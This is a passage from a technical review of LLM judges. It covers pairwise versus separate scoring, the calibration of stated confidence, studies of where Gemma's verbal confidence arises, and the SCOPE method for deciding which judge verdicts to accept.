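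The recovery figures for pairs match the agreement column rescaled so that guessing scores zero (2 × 0.806 − 1 = 0.612). A narrow win apparently counts as much as a wide one, so these figures don't show how much better the chosen answers were. Direct comparison was right 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, so its recovery would probably be higher if the measure took the size of the gap into account.

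The 7,000 pairs also include 500 easy ones, in which a decent answer is paired with the deliberately bad one. If both methods got all 500 right, agreement on the other pairs would be about 57% for scores and 79% for comparisons, or 15% and 58% on the recovery scale. The easy pairs inflate both results, but they don't account for the difference.

### Four candidates instead of two

Landesberg warns against assuming that the same gain will appear with four candidates. Four answers make six pairs, and a program has to combine the six verdicts into one choice. In a small test, this did worse than four separate scores:

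| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, four scores | Recovery, six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Using only four of them gave slightly better results than using all six (14.5% and 73.2%), perhaps because the test is noisy. The main result, on 5,000 prompts, was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). With 40 prompts, a similar interval would extend about 25 points either way, so GPT-5's 11-point deficit could easily be chance.

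A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts suggests the opposite. Combining the available comparisons raised recovery for four candidates from 20.7% to 51.3%, but prompts had fewer than two comparisons on average, and almost no prompt had all six. Landesberg treats this result as exploratory. A developer with four candidates would need to test both methods on the actual task.

### Doubts about the scoring judge

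GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% of the possible gain on 40 prompts but only 21.0% on 5,000, a difference too large to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a different model produced the scores for the larger set.

Landesberg says the judge there was GPT-5 at a temperature of 0. Landesberg and Narayan, however, say that GPT-5 didn't offer that temperature and that they used the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano, which ran at 0. In a separate test by Landesberg, GPT-4.1-nano's scores correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the 0.47 and 0.27 in the main results, but GPT-4.1-nano's recovery was only 2%.

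This evidence is circumstantial, but if GPT-4.1-nano did produce the scores, the rise in recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% reflects a stronger judge as well as direct comparison. The reference would also favor GPT-5's comparisons, because it is based on GPT-5's own ratings. The explanation of why scores tie would still hold, but it would be unclear how much of the gain came from comparing answers directly.

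Results for other judges suggest that the gain depends on the model. Landesberg had five judges score answers to 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 tied far less often and had the highest recovery, though it may also benefit from its similarity to GPT-5. The other four had similar tie rates but very different recoveries, so ties aren't the only problem. A developer can count ties without any labels, and a judge that rarely ties has less to gain from direct comparison.

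### Asking for the probability that A is better

For 490 pairs, Landesberg compared three ways to measure confidence in a choice between A and B:

- **A rating:** The judge gives a confidence from 1 to 5 along with its choice.
- **Token probability:** The judge answers "A" or "B", and the confidence comes from the probabilities of those two tokens.
- **A probability question:** The judge answers "What is the probability that Response A is better than Response B?" with a number from 0 to 1.

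The probability question combines the verdict and the confidence in one number. An answer of 0.9 favours A strongly, 0.1 favours B equally strongly, and 0.5 favours neither. Landesberg grouped the answers into five ranges and compared the average probability in each with how often A had the higher reference score:

| Range | Probability question: average | A won | Token probability: average | A won |
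|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between the probability and the result was 0.12 for the probability question and 0.27 for token probability. Unlike ECE, this average gives each range the same weight, however many pairs it contains. Most token probabilities were in the two outer ranges, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by size would probably raise their average. For the probability question, the weighted average can't exceed 0.23, the largest gap in any range. The probability question's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on how Landesberg averaged the gaps.

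The judge's probabilities were informative only at the extremes. Between 0.2 and 0.8, A's win rate stayed within a few points of 50%, with no consistent upward trend. For example, when the judge gave A an average probability of 0.69, A won 46% of the time, less often than at 0.43. The paper doesn't list the number of pairs in each range, and differences of this size could be noise. A developer could treat the probabilities as three categories: B is probably better, unclear, and A is probably better.

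The usual cutoff of 0.5 would therefore also be a poor one, because between 0.6 and 0.8 it selects A, which lost more often than it won. The analysis may have counted pairs with equal reference scores as cases where A did not win, which would make all of A's rates somewhat too low.

Landesberg suggests that the probability question makes the judge deliberate about its uncertainty, whereas token probabilities show its confidence after it has settled on an answer. But the prompt requires a single number with no explanation, so any deliberation wouldn't appear in the output. The two methods also used different prompts, which may affect the result. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* likewise found token probabilities too high for most judges. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which audits earlier comparisons of stated and token-based confidence, found at least one that didn't specify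 the prompt used to get its token scores. Without that detail, it's hard to tell whether two studies' results differ because of the models or only because of the method.

The question is also vague about what the probability means. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer a given answer. By this definition, if 70% of people would prefer essay A to essay B, the correct probability for A is 0.7. But if the reference label records only the majority's choice, A wins every such comparison, and a judge that always gives 0.7 looks underconfident. Landesberg's reference has a similar limitation because it reduces each answer to one score. A prompt could instead ask what share of readers would prefer A, but testing that number requires several human votes per pair.

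A developer can partly check the probabilities without labels by swapping the answers. If a judge gives essay A a 0.69 chance of being better when A comes first, it should give essay B 0.31 when B comes first. If it gives B 0.55 instead, the order has influenced at least one of the probabilities. Averaging the two estimates for A, 0.69 and 0.45, gives 0.57, which is in the range where Landesberg's judge was uninformative. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who can we trust?* that inconsistencies in judges' comparison probabilities limit how well they can rank answers directly.

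### Turning score gaps into probabilities

Separate scores can also provide a probability if the developer has some human choices to fit it to. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses this formula:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × s))

Here s is A's score minus B's, and β determines how much a one-point gap counts. For example, with β at 0.6, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.77. The study chose β for each judge using pairs where people had picked a winner. Most of the resulting probabilities were roughly calibrated, except those for Qwen3.5-27B, which was right about 10 percentage points less often than predicted at every level.

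This formula gives a probability of 0.5 whenever two answers have equal scores. For a judge that ties on 60% of pairs, the formula would provide no information about which answer is better in those pairs, including many where a direct comparison could identify the better one.

### Intervals that were too narrow but still useful

Another option is to ask the judge for a confidence interval with each score. Landesberg did this on 500 prompts, asking for 95% intervals such as "85, between 78 and 92". The intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals would need to be about 1.7 times as wide to reach 95%.

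The widths still helped to identify prompts worth checking. For each prompt, the gain from checking is the difference in reference score between the best answer and the judge's choice. It had the following correlations with three measures of uncertainty:

| Measure | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Gap between the top two scores | 0.01 |
| Spread of five repeated scores | 0.26 |
| Width of the stated interval | 0.26 |

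The gap between the top two scores was useless because it was almost always zero. The other two correlations are modest but useful in practice. Suppose a developer could check a quarter of the prompts and replace each wrong choice with the best answer. Choosing those prompts at random would give an average reference score of 0.798, choosing the ones with the widest intervals would give 0.808, and perfect selection would give 0.836. Choosing by width therefore gives about 26% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over random selection. Making every interval 1.7 times as wide would correct the coverage but not change this result, because the intervals would stay in the same order.

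A wide interval was only a weak sign that the judge had chosen wrongly (correlation 0.08), but a better sign of how serious a mistake would be (0.34). The width is therefore useful for deciding what to review, but it shouldn't be read as the chance of an error. Even a likely mistake may not be worth a reviewer's time if the two answers are nearly equal.

The widths worked about as well on 150 prompts that Landesberg had set aside, but in a further test on 300 prompts their correlation with the gain was only 0.10. That test also checked whether the benefit came from making the judge think harder. Telling it to reason step by step used far more tokens and lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%, while asking for an interval did not reduce accuracy.

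Averaging repeated scores also breaks many ties. With five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, and the judge picked the best answer 51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%. In a simulation, the judge repeated the scoring only for the top two answers, and only when their scores were close. It picked the best answer 51.0% of the time, with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

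### A 1-to-5 scale in practice

Landesberg recommends the probability question over a 1-to-5 rating. The recommendation might be right, but the study doesn't support it, because the calibration table covers only the other two methods and the rest of the paper gives no calibration results for the rating.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, do report results for this kind of scale. They gave GPT-5 a reference story and two others, and asked which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference. People wrote some of the stories for a Reddit forum, and language models wrote others from the same prompts. Two people independently labelled 100 of these triplets to test the judge. They agreed with each other on 86%, and GPT-5 agreed with them 81% of the time on average.

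The judge returned a JSON object containing an analysis, then verdicts on plot, characters, setting, tone, theme, style and overall similarity, and finally a confidence rating. The prompt stated that the rating applied only to the overall verdict, which avoids the ambiguity in the JSON object for the 1929 essays. The prompt did not allow draws, but the judge could indicate a near-tie with a rating of 1, which was defined as meaning that the stories were too similar to tell apart consistently.

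GPT-5 never used the 1, and gave a rating of 5 to 69 of the 100 triplets. With two human labels for each triplet, there are 200 comparisons between the judge and a person. Subtracting the results for a rating of 5 from the total gives the middle row:

| Judge's rating | Triplets | Comparisons with a person | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 138 | 128 | 92.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 31 | 62 | 34 | 55% |
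| All | 100 | 200 | 162 | 81.0% |

Thennal D K and Hatzel describe the agreement at ratings of 2 and 3 as essentially random. At a rating of 4, the judge's agreement was also at chance level when the human annotator was confident. The five-point scale therefore worked more like a yes-or-no signal, since only verdicts rated 5 were worth trusting without a check.

That signal was fairly good, with an AUROC of about 0.76 when the ratings are treated as two levels. This is better than GPT-4.1's 0.68 on JudgeBench, though the tasks are very different and only 31 triplets had a lower rating. GPT-5 wrote its analysis before giving the rating, which may have helped. A developer who set the threshold at 4, assuming that a 4 meant confident, would have lost much of the benefit.

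A rating of 5 also tended to mark easy cases. The judge agreed with the human annotator 97.0% of the time when the annotator was just as certain, but only 66.7% when the annotator had little confidence. The researchers kept only verdicts rated 5 for some of their main comparisons, but warned that this probably favours easier triplets. Their overall conclusion, that models' stories resemble one another more than people's do, also held without the filter.

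In a comparison between two models, the same filter could act much like dropping ties from a win rate, because it would remove many near-equal pairs. The remaining confident verdicts may all be correct, but they overstate how often a user would notice a difference.

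## What a stated confidence reflects: experiments on Gemma and other models

GPT-5's top confidence rating was a useful signal in the story comparisons, but its lower ratings were not. The usefulness of a stated confidence depends on what produces it. It could reflect token probability, a separate assessment of the answer, or little more than a habit of writing high numbers.

Most research on what a stated confidence reflects uses models that answer factual questions, because it is clear whether their answers are right. A judge also answers a question when it decides which text is better, so the same process may well produce its confidence. But none of the experiments on internal activations below used a judge, and naming a person or a date is much simpler than comparing two essays.

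### The claim that asking works

The practice of asking for a confidence owes much to Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. There was already some evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, spoils the calibration of its token probabilities. The researchers asked five models for an answer and the probability that it was right. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than sampling agreement over ten answers, often with about half the error. These are GPT-4's calibration errors on trivia, science questions and questions about common misconceptions:

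| Measure | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Simply asking the model for its confidence cut the error by two-thirds on trivia but barely changed it on science. The large gain on science came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each, which makes the model consider alternatives. A judge that can return only A, B or a tie has fewer alternatives to list, though Hsiao's prompt uses a similar idea by making a judge argue both sides.

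Later results were less encouraging, especially for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recommends screening for this before attempting calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that stated confidence also clusters near the maximum in long answers to science questions, and that it doesn't correlate with accuracy in instruction-tuned models.

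Even a well-calibrated confidence may not behave like a probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. This is incoherent, like thinking someone is more likely to have been born in 1980 than in the 1980s.

### Stored while answering or computed on request

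In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. The model first answered trivia questions. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, which asked for a confidence rating in the form of a phrase such as "Almost certain" and allowed no reasoning. The ratings were reasonably good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

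The experiments focused on two tokens: the line break directly after the answer, and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. A language model's activations (its internal numerical state) at one token can depend only on the text up to that token. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so any confidence present at the line break must have arisen without a request.

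They tested this by changing the activations and observing the rating:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the average activations for low-confidence answers from those for high-confidence answers, which gives a "confidence direction". Pushing the activations at the line break along this direction raised the rating, and pushing the other way lowered it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 of about 60. At the final colon it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break did nothing.
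- **Patching.** They overwrote the answer's activations with averages from other trials, and the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered part of the lost confidence.
- **Noising.** Replacing the line break's activations with an average over confident and unconfident trials partly disrupted the rating.
- **Swapping.** They copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were the same as before. A copy from another high-confidence trial had much less effect, so the line break holds more than the content of the answer.
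- **Blocking.** They stopped the final colon from reading the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. In a shortened prompt, stopping the colon from reading the line break changed about 21%. Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

Together, these results suggest that Gemma 3 assesses the answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result, and retrieves it for the rating. The blocking result is the weakest evidence, because blocking the direct route left most ratings intact and had no effect in the original, longer prompt. The researchers' explanation is that the hundred or more tokens in between can carry the same information. They describe storage as the main mechanism in their tests but not necessarily the only one. Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, as did most of the tests on Magistral Small,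 a reasoning model. Noising the line break had little effect on Magistral Small because its reasoning also contained the information.

The second question was whether the rating only restates the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

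The stated confidence reflected more than the answer's average token probability, but it was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The average token probability did this with an AUROC of 0.75.

If judges work the same way, a confidence field right after the verdict reflects an assessment made while the judge was writing the verdict, rather than a second look at the essays. One difference is that a judge's prompt normally asks for the confidence before the judge starts writing, so the assessment would be prompted.

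### Confidence and commitment

Three months later, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested what the extra information might be. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to reply "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice before they stated their confidence.

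The main measure compares how well the same confidence predicts two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for committing − AUROC for being right

Stated confidence predicted what the model would do next clearly better than it predicted whether the model was right. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for token probability.

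A positive gap isn't enough to show that confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model states 0.8 on half its answers and 0.4 on the other half, is perfectly calibrated, and commits only when it states 0.8. Its confidence predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because a fifth of the answers at 0.8 are wrong and two-fifths of those at 0.4 are right. The gap is 0.29, nearly twice the one Kumaran measured, even though the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

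Kumaran addresses this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). In the reverse test, token probability still predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63) after the part it shares with stated confidence was removed.

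So the extra information in stated confidence was not extra evidence about the answer. Kumaran interprets it as readiness to commit. It could also reflect the model's mistakes about its own answers, since a model that wrongly judges an answer to be good will probably both rate it highly and commit to it. The test can't separate these explanations, but a developer who wants to find wrong answers faces the same problem under either one.

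The evidence from the four reasoning models is less conclusive. Their gap was just as large, but much of their uncertainty is in the reasoning rather than the final answer token, so token probability is a poor proxy for evidence of correctness. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them.

Kumaran also trained a simple classifier on Gemma 4 31B's activations at the position after the answer. It predicted the model's later decision to commit with an AUROC of 0.94, before any text about committing had appeared. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared with the answer. Kumaran then removed the part of the confidence direction that it shared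 with token probability and steered the model along the remainder. Steering towards low confidence made the model reply "I don't know" more often.

For a judge, committing would mean standing by A or B instead of returning a tie or passing the pair to a person. Kumaran didn't test this. If the result carries over, high confidence mainly shows that the judge would not have used either alternative, which is less than most developers want to learn from it.

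### Whether the two accounts conflict

In both studies, the model forms a self-assessment right after the answer that differs from token probability and influences what the model does later. The March paper calls this self-assessment a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, while the June paper finds that the part beyond token probability has little to do with whether the answer is right. The March experiments never tested that part separately against correctness, so the June result qualifies the March interpretation without contradicting its measurements. The evidence from activations comes mainly from Gemma models in both studies, and the studies share an author, so a replication by another group on a different family of models would be valuable.

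Other work supports the view that reporting confidence is partly separate from assessing an answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence, and intervening on it substantially improved calibration. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured several signals before and after a turn meant to persuade a model to change its answer. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while that of the answer's likelihood fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. The model was underconfident by about 30 points both times, an exception to the usual pattern of overconfidence.

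### Confidence in answers from elsewhere

A judge usually assesses text that it didn't write. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* comes closest to testing this. It asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to state their confidence in answers that the researchers supplied. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the two answers equal confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the correct one less in 22%. They could recognise obviously unsuitable answers, such as those that belonged to another question, and gave them an average confidence of 0.18.

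Wording affected the models' confidence more than correctness did. When the researchers replaced one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's preferred form, confidence rose by 0.114, about twice the difference between correct and wrong answers. The preferred form was closer to what the models would have written. On questions a model had got wrong, it was slightly more confident (by 0.044) in its own wrong answer than in another model's, although the prompt didn't identify the source of either. This resembles the preference for answers from related models in PRIMEAPE. A larger model might do better, but a developer can test this by rewording a correct answer and checking whether the judge's confidence changes.

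Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that overconfidence comes from suggestibility. When a model is unsure, a question that contains a claim, such as someone's year of birth, may make the model more confident in that claim. Landesberg's question about the probability that A is better than B also contains a claim, so swapping the answers would test for suggestibility as well as order effects.

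*Same Answer, Different Confidence* also shows why comparisons of stated confidence with token probability disagree so often. The researchers kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt in which they measured the answer's token probability. With just the bare question as the prompt, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had produced the answer, token probability's AUROC rose to 0.76. The change of prompt reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, by more than chance could explain. The effect was much smaller for multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a choice between A and B.

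Stated confidence isn't always so sensitive to the set-up. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini's confidence in answers to factual questions was about equally well calibrated across paraphrased prompts and several rating scales.

### Too high on hard questions, too low on easy ones

The judges tested on JudgeBench and on the school answers had similar average confidence on easy and hard sets. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a milder form of this pattern in 11 models that answered questions. Across their tests, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. But they were overconfident on difficult logic problems and underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did well. In people, psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

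Different kinds of question vary in more than difficulty, so the researchers also created LifeEval, which changes only the difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability for each guess. With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models adjusted too little for the easier task, since their confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the actual probability rose by 82.

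Noise alone can explain this. If confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. The amount of noise differs greatly between models. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 in the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 in the other six. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

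One of the tests resembles pointwise judging. The models read 2,000 answers, half of them deliberately false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. Their average confidence was too high, which means they overestimated how likely the false answers were to be correct.

Models may also be poor at recognising which tasks are hard. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam identified the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks had little relation to their success. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on tasks the model had rated easy.

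### Comparing models at the same accuracy

If confidence reacts too little to difficulty, a more accurate model will tend to look better calibrated than a less accurate one even when both report confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, demonstrate this with a model that states the same confidence q on every answer. If its accuracy is a, then:

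- ECE = |a − q|
- Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

A model that states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. If a second model states the same confidence but is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.10 and its Brier score is 0.17. The second model scores better because it answers more questions correctly, but its confidence is no more informative.

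The researchers propose three ways to control for this. One compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Another reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy equals the other's. In the third, both models rate the same pool of answers. An invented example shows the effect of reweighting:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
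| Confidence on every answer | 95% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| ECE with both at 60% accuracy | 0.35 | 0.30 |

One model's calibration lead over another can reverse when the two are compared at equal accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found many such reversals when they compared small models with large ones and reasoning modes with ordinary ones, using open models on five datasets. The model with the lower expected calibration error kept its lead under all three controls in only 28% of 120 comparisons. Some of the calibration advantage that earlier studies credited to size or reasoning therefore came from accuracy.

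Reweighting can be unfair in the other direction. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its accuracy to 60% gives it an ECE of 0.20. That is worse than the 0.15 of a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 75%. The ordinary ECE is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know how far to trust one judge's stated confidence on one task. The controls are for comparing how well different models assess themselves. Of the three, rating a shared pool of answers is the most natural for pointwise judges, because it is what they already do.

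### Recent frontier models

On *ConfidenceBench*, whose four-option questions include some that are deliberately unanswerable, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort.

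Accuracy also affects Brier scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% on every question. The confidence it stated improved on that by 0.04. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for stating 70.5% on every question. The volunteer's confidence was therefore far more informative than Gemini's, although their Brier scores were almost equal.

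Two later studies include newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested them on reading charts. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed them three handwritten exam answers about happiness and had them match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. Lee's task is closer to judging, because the models had to assess other people's writing.

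| Model | Charts: accuracy | Charts: confidence | Authors: accuracy | Authors: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 89% | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 98% | 63% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 98% | 76% | 87% |
| Grok (4.6 for charts, 4.5 for authors) | 94% | 89% | 35% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 | – | – | 23% | 88% |

Overconfidence is no longer universal. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on both tasks, by 27 points on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence and accuracy both fell by 34 points from the first task to the second. But DeepSeek V4 had the highest confidence of the six models on the second task, where it was less accurate than the one-third expected from random guessing.

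A matching average doesn't show that a model can identify its own errors. For five of the six models in Lee's study, confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. The study used only three texts, chosen because the youngest author wrote the most formally, so this may be an extreme case. But Sánchez also reports that, in a harder test where models searched a folder of financial documents, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

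## Checking confidence without asking for it: SCOPE, VERA and human labels

If a judge's stated confidence is unreliable, a developer can look for other signs that a verdict is doubtful. The judge's probability for its choice may shift when the order of the two answers is swapped, its activations may differ between right and wrong verdicts, or another judge may disagree with it. None of these signals comes with a cutoff, so the developer still needs some human-checked verdicts to set one.

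### One probability from two orders

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) builds its confidence signal from token probabilities. The judge reads each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and answers "A" or "B" without an explanation. SCOPE then averages the two probabilities the judge gave the same response, whose letter changes with the order.

Suppose the judge compares the two essays on the 1929 crash. It gives essay A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first, but 0.3 when B comes first. The average is 0.6, so the verdict is A by a small margin. A developer who ran only the first order would have seen 0.9.

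SCOPE then turns the average, p, into an entropy, which is highest when p is 0.5:

s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

For the essays, s is 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693. An average of 0.9 would give 0.325. Converting the average to entropy doesn't change which verdicts look doubtful, because entropy falls steadily as the average moves away from 0.5 in either direction. A cutoff on entropy is therefore equivalent to a cutoff on the average's distance from 0.5, and all the extra information comes from judging the pair in the second order.

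Averaging also hides the difference between a slight, stable preference and one that depends heavily on position. A judge that gives essay A a probability of 0.6 in both orders gets the same score as one that gives it 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. SCOPE treats both verdicts as doubtful, which is reasonable for a filter, but a developer who wants to know why a verdict is doubtful should store both probabilities.

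Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. These are the AUROCs on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Stated confidence | Token probability, one order | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.497 | 0.658 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.450 | 0.704 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.457 | 0.706 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.484 | 0.741 | 0.744 |

Stated confidence identified errors no better than guessing. Adding the second order, which doubles the number of calls, improved ranking a good deal for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge but hardly at all for the Llama judge. The other two benchmarks show the same contrast.

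Stated confidence had the lower calibration error in seven of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. But good calibration doesn't help decide which verdicts to accept if correct verdicts don't tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

All four judges date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so current frontier models may behave differently. Many of them also don't return the token probabilities that the method needs.

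### Choosing which verdicts to accept

SCOPE's second part sets the cutoff. The developer picks a tolerable error rate among accepted verdicts, say 10%, and collects pairs with human labels. SCOPE tries every possible cutoff on those pairs and keeps the most generous one that satisfies

wrong verdicts accepted ≤ 0.10 × all verdicts accepted − 1

The "− 1" is a safety margin. An invented example with 400 labelled pairs:

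| Accept if the preferred answer's average is at least | Accepted | Wrong | Most errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 17 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 280 | 34 | 27 |

Of these three cutoffs, SCOPE would choose 0.85. The verdict on the 1929 essays averaged 0.6, so it would go to a person or a stronger judge. The margin matters most when few verdicts qualify. At a 10% target, SCOPE accepts nothing unless at least ten labelled verdicts pass the cutoff, and if only ten do, all must be right.

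The experiments used half of the pairs to set the cutoff and the other half to test it, over 1,000 random splits. At a target error rate of 0.10, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 0.097 and 0.099 for every judge on all three benchmarks. Without a filter, the judges were wrong on 12% to 27% of pairs.

The share of verdicts SCOPE accepted depended on the task. On MT-Bench, it accepted 25% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 50% to 54% of the others'. On RewardBench, it accepted 98% of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts, but that judge was wrong on only 10.6% of those pairs after averaging, so there was little to filter out. On JudgeBench, which is much harder, it accepted 2% and 11% of the verdicts from the two smaller Qwen judges. With the target tightened to 5% on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 7% of Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts.

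The paper reports that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler method that sets the cutoff without a margin. The simpler method also used a different confidence signal, token probability from one order. SCOPE's better signal probably explains most of the gain, because a safety margin can only reduce the number of accepted verdicts.

### How far the guarantee goes

Badshah and colleagues present the 10% limit as a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new pairs and the labelled ones could swap places without changing anything systematic. Random draws from one pool of pairs satisfy this assumption, but it may fail if the labelled pairs come from last year's chatbot and the new pairs come from this year's.

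The argument expresses the target as a running total, to which each correct accepted verdict adds −0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9. The rule requires this total to be −1 or lower on the labelled pairs, so it would stay below zero even after a wrong verdict on one new pair. The proof then sets the new pair's expected contribution equal to the average contribution of all the pairs, including the new one.

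That last step doesn't hold, because SCOPE picks the cutoff that works well on the labelled pairs, and the new pair has no part in the choice. A judge that is wrong 12% of the time, whatever its confidence, would by luck get its ten most confident verdicts all right in more than a quarter of labelled samples. SCOPE would then find an acceptable cutoff, but the judge would still be wrong on 12% of the new verdicts SCOPE accepted, even though the new pairs came from the same source as the labelled ones.

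The rule is therefore a sensible margin of safety, and the experiments support it for signals that rank verdicts, but it is not guaranteed to work for every signal. It is weakest when the signal is weak, as with Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench, where the AUROC was 0.58.

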